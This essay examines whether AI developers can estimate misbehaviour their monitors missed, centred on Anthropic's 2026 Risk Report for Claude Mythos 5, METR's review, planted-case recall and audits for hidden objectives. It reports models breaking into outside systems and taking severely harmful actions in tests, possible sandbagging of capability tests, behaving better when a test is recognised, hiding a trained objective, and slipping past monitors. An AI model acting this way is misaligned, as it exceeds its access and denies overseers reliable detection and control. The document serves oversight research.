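Opportunities are also the hardest denominator to count, because a developer can count only the ones it knows about. OpenAI had provided the software store so that agents could install packages without contacting public sites directly, but the store had flaws that let them reach the internet, and some of those flaws were previously unknown. For its July review, Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and that selection did not include the January run.

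## Can AI developers estimate how much misbehaviour they have missed?

In August, three weeks after Anthropic found the first of its incidents, it published a judgement about misbehaviour it had not detected. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that only the company uses, up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". In February it had said "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April it had called the overall risk from an earlier model "very low, but higher than for previous models".

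The August report breaks the risk from each kind of misalignment into three factors:

**expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent**

The first factor is the hardest to estimate, because there may be kinds of misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic calls misalignment "known" if there is reason to think it exists, and "unknown" otherwise. It is "severe" if it could contribute to a catastrophe by one of eight routes, such as sabotaging safety research. It is "pervasive" if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing should reveal it. It is "context-dependent" if it needs conditions so narrow that training and testing could plausibly miss it.

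The report's third claim is that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. This is partly a matter of definition, since a tendency counts as pervasive only if one would expect to have seen it. Anthropic is less confident in the fourth claim, that the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low. That claim would probably cover a model that behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the third claim on its own terms but points out that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

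### Would the evidence look different if something were hidden?

Anthropic gives four supports for the third claim. Each is worth something only if it would probably look different were the misalignment there.

| Support | What Anthropic concludes from it | If misalignment were present and hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely | Looks the same if the earlier models hid it too |
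| Experiments in training misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely | Looks the same, because the experiments used other models |
| The training these models received | Somewhat unlikely | Looks different if engineers can recognise training that causes it |
| Tests of these models (the alignment assessment) | Unlikely | Looks different if the tests can bring it out |

Anthropic trained the two models in much the same way as earlier ones, in which it had found no severe pervasive misalignment. People have also used the earlier models for longer, so problems have had more time to surface. But on 15 July nobody yet knew about the incident that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused in January. The record of earlier models was therefore less complete than the people relying on it thought, although the incident doesn't refute the claim, because Anthropic regards it as a known kind of misalignment.

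In the experiments, researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned and succeeded. The misalignment was not subtle, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would go so far by accident. The results would be the same whatever is true of Mythos 5, but they can change the initial estimate of how likely it is to have a hidden tendency. Selection bias could affect even that estimate, because researchers would not have recorded a subtle tendency that they produced without noticing. Anthropic says it has become less confident in the support these experiments provide since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

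The argument from training depends least on the model's behaviour, because engineers can inspect the tasks they set and what they rewarded. However, Anthropic discloses mistakes in its training. According to Mowshowitz, these mistakes include training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and exposing the models' written reasoning to grading, which may teach a model to write whatever reasoning scores well.

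Anthropic later searched its models' training, back to the Claude 4 series, for the source of the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident. It found no definitive cause, even though its researchers already knew what the tendency looked like. Seeing nothing in training that would cause misbehaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model has no undiscovered tendencies.

The last of the four, the alignment assessment, is the only one that looks for misalignment in the models' own behaviour. In September Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in the incidents. Researchers later built a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The assessment had missed this tendency because its tests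 had never included such an exercise.

### One assumption under several supports

Anthropic combines two judgements of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" into an overall "very unlikely". This is reasonable if one judgement could be wrong without the others being wrong too. But several of them depend on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight of them.

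Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and faces three checks, each of which a misaligned model would pass one time in three. If the checks fail independently, a model that passes all three has about a 0.4% chance of being misaligned. But if a quarter of the possible misaligned models can pass every check, and the rest still pass each one a third of the time, the chance is 3%, and further checks of the same kind could never bring it below 2.7%.

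Anthropic bases the first claim on tests of the skills that hiding would require, in which the models perform poorly. They are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising actions and choosing when to act. But a model that was good at these things might do badly on the tests on purpose. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and accepts that many of the report's other claims would fail if the first one did.

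Anthropic reasons that its monitoring would have detected badly misaligned models. Mowshowitz objects more bluntly that the company had not noticed real break-ins in its own tests until events at OpenAI prompted a search. Claude made no attempt to hide what it did in those runs, which makes the delay harder to excuse, though it also means the runs are arguably not evidence about covert capabilities.

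### Agreement for a different reason

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

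The reviewers' conclusion therefore rests on the second factor in the equation, the harm a misaligned model could do, and hardly at all on the first. To see what follows, assume that safeguards fail half the time, and that a misaligned model would have one chance in 10,000 of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is weak and one in ten if it is strong:

| Chance that the model is misaligned | Risk from a weak model | Risk from a strong model |
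|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

An evaluator who can't tell 1% from 20% can still call the weak model's risk low, but for the strong model she needs to know which row applies. Models are getting stronger quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

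Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it was not a second search for misbehaviour. They describe it as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

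Anthropic had conceded part of this before the review appeared. In its September account of the incidents, it wrote that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem. It also signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate the four incidents. Under the agreement, METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who may share confidential information.

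### Measuring recall with planted cases

Nobody can score a monitor on cases that nobody has found. A developer can instead plant some, by writing or staging transcripts that contain misbehaviour and mixing them with ordinary ones. The share that the monitor flags is its recall on planted cases. If real cases are equally easy to spot, then:

**real cases missed = real cases found × (1 − recall) ÷ recall**

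A monitor that flags 160 of 200 planted cases has a recall of 80% on those cases. If its recall on real cases is the same and it has found eight of them, it has probably missed about two. If its recall on real cases is only 20%, it has missed about 32, and the test with planted cases would not reveal this lower recall.

Anthropic runs automated monitors over transcripts after its agents have finished work ("offline monitoring"). Its August report evaluates these monitors, and the incidents later provided a small test on real cases. Anthropic ran new offline monitors, designed to flag sabotage and extreme recklessness, on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, which worried the company most, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A separate set of monitors, which can block an agent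 while it is working, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Catching two of three incidents is compatible with a recall anywhere from 9% to 99%. Anthropic also already knew about the incidents when it tested the new offline monitors, so even this result may overstate how well they work.

A monitor's recall also applies only to the activity it covers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the cybersecurity side of the report, notes that offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. If a monitor with 80% recall covers 90% of the work, it will catch at most 72% of misbehaviour unless the misbehaviour is concentrated in the part it covers.

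Such gaps can last for months. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Throughout that period, a manager could have taken the lack of alerts from those chats as good news.

### Searching a model for a secret that someone put there

Researchers can also plant a tendency in a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned that graders gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and it added chocolate where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective, and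 three found it. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, while the others also had access to its internal workings and training data.

Three out of four is encouraging for developers, who have that kind of access to their own models, but less so for outsiders, who usually lack it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the task to an AI investigator, which at first did worse than the human teams, finding the root cause in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel attempts raised this to 42%.

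These figures probably overstate how often an audit would find a tendency that arose by accident. The teams knew they were in an exercise and had reason to keep looking, whereas an auditor with an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Marks and colleagues had also taught their model about the graders' flaws using documents written for the purpose, which teams with the training data could search for. If a tendency arose by accident, the training data may contain no such documents.

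Recall measured with planted behaviours depends on how they were planted as well as on the auditor. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*, a collection for testing auditing methods. Behaviours implanted with invented documents were easier to find than those taught by demonstration, and stronger training against confessing made behaviours even harder to find.

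Planted cases can also be harder to detect than real ones. Researchers usually train these models to hide the planted misbehaviour, while Claude concealed nothing in its four incidents. But a developer can plant only what it has thought of. Before July, Anthropic had not thought of testing the situation in which Mythos 5 did the most harm, so it probably would not have planted a case of it either.

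### A rate in tests is not a rate in use

Suppose a company tests two AI agents on the same scenarios to find out how often they cheat. Agent A cheats in 1% of runs and Agent B in 50%.

A gap this wide must reflect some difference between the agents. But neither percentage measures how often an agent cheats in ordinary work, because test designers choose situations where cheating is possible and tempting. If one real task in 1,000 is like that, and the agents never cheat otherwise, Agent B would cheat in one task in 2,000 and Agent A in one in 100,000. But if customers gave Agent A tempting work one time in ten, it would cheat in one task in 1,000, more often than Agent B.

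Those examples make the test rate too high an estimate of the rate in real use. But the estimate will be too low if models recognise tests and behave better in them. If a model recognises 90% of the scenarios as tests and never cheats in those, a measured rate of 1% means it cheats in 10% of the scenarios it takes for real work.

Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues had models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. If given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges.

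Recognising a test also changes how a model behaves. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers made it less aware of being tested, it acted covertly more often, so some of the improvement came from recognising the test.

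Evaluators still disagree about how much awareness of being tested weakens the results for current models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model's awareness of testing may have made the assessment less sensitive. In August, Anthropic argued that such awareness only partly undermines its assessment, but listed as a limitation that it may have underestimated the problem. Mowshowitz thinks awareness could undermine the assessment much more, and most of all when the model is dangerous.

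In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic found that the later models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. On the real internet they might have stopped, or they might have carried on while wrongly stating that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. A simulation can't show which they would do, because there the statement is always correct.

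The UK's AI Security Institute, which had its own incident with Mythos 5, faced the same difficulty. Both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated.

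### What stored runs make easier

The most direct way to get around test recognition is to search stored transcripts of real use again with a better monitor. This resembles the sudden scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's clients, except that the developer can do it at any time and on the same cases. If the old monitor flagged 12 cases and the new one brings the total in the same transcripts to 40, the old monitor's recall was at most 30%. It may have been lower, because both monitors can miss the same cases.

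Developers can also read transcripts at random, without the expense and intrusion of investigating random employees. They would need to because even a wide search can miss misbehaviour. In Anthropic's widest search, Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. The remaining 472 million could contain other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, which need not involve a web address.

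Reading a random 10,000 of the rest would reveal little about rare misbehaviour. If the readers had a recall of 80% and found nothing, the upper limit by the rule of three would still be about 177,000 bad transcripts. Lowering that limit to 100 would take nearly 18 million readings, about twice as many as Claude reviewed in that search. Software could read that many, but someone would then have to measure its recall.

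AI developers can run a model through the same situation repeatedly, which is impossible with a person. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems and then stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. The original run alone makes the model look fairly responsible, but its good behaviour may have been luck.

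Researchers can question a model in the same way, varying what they tell it. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. But its answers were inconsistent, so they measure hidden misbehaviour no better than surveys of athletes measure doping.

### Ten thousand copies are not ten thousand employees

Counting runs of a model can easily mislead, because every run uses the same underlying system. Employees differ, so one traitor is little evidence about the rest, but a tendency in a model may be present in every copy. In the table below, each employee has a separate one in 2,000 chance of being a spy. The model has a one in 2,000 chance of having a tendency to misbehave, in which case it misbehaves in every run.

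| | 10,000 employees | 10,000 runs of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cases | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no cases at all | 0.7% | 99.95% |
| If there are any cases | Usually a handful | All 10,000 |

Real models are less uniform than this, since their behaviour depends on the task and partly on chance. But a tendency that appears only under certain conditions can be absent from a million runs and then appear in most runs where those conditions hold. Repeating the same test will not uncover it, and the rule of three, which assumes independent checks, gives a false sense of precision.

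Dependence also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments about its safeguards. In its fifth claim, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably have to make many harmful attempts, that many of them would happen where monitors are running, and that the monitors would probably catch at least one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one of 30 attempts is 96%. But if there is instead a 10% chance that the monitor can recognise this kind of attempt at all, the chance of catching anything is 10%, whether the model makes one attempt or 30.

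The monitor may also share the model's blind spots. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. They propose that outside evaluators working inside a developer should separately test whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect a group of agents operating without permission, and whether the monitors can be trusted.

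Because copies of a model share tendencies, a developer that confirms misbehaviour in one copy knows what to test for in all the others. Catching Ames gave the FBI no similar way to find out which of his colleagues would also spy. Anthropic was able to measure Mythos 5's willingness to do harm at 80% because one run had revealed what to test for.

### Who can check the estimate?

Anthropic's assessment of "low" and METR's agreement with it are both judgements, and outsiders have few figures with which to form their own. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence before making such judgements, and to publish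 as much of that evidence as they can.

She gives three reasons. First, competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from publications. Second, scientists outside the industry would have different incentives, because they could suffer from a catastrophe but stand to gain much less than employees from moving fast. Third, published evidence would let people judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

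To help readers check its estimate of hidden misbehaviour, a developer could publish how many test cases it planted, how it made them, how many its monitors flagged and how much of the company's work the monitors covered. Readers could then redo the estimate with a lower recall (the share of cases the monitors catch) and see whether the conclusion still held. They could also suggest situations the developer had not thought to test, although publication would not reveal cases that every monitor had missed.

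Companies have a reason to withhold evidence. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods without publishing its prompts or code.

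This reason for withholding information is stronger for research methods than for a monitor's recall, because publishing the recall seems unlikely to help a competitor build a more capable model. Withholding evidence about monitoring also has a downside, as the October review showed. The examples missing from Anthropic's public report had lowered the reviewers' opinion of its monitoring.
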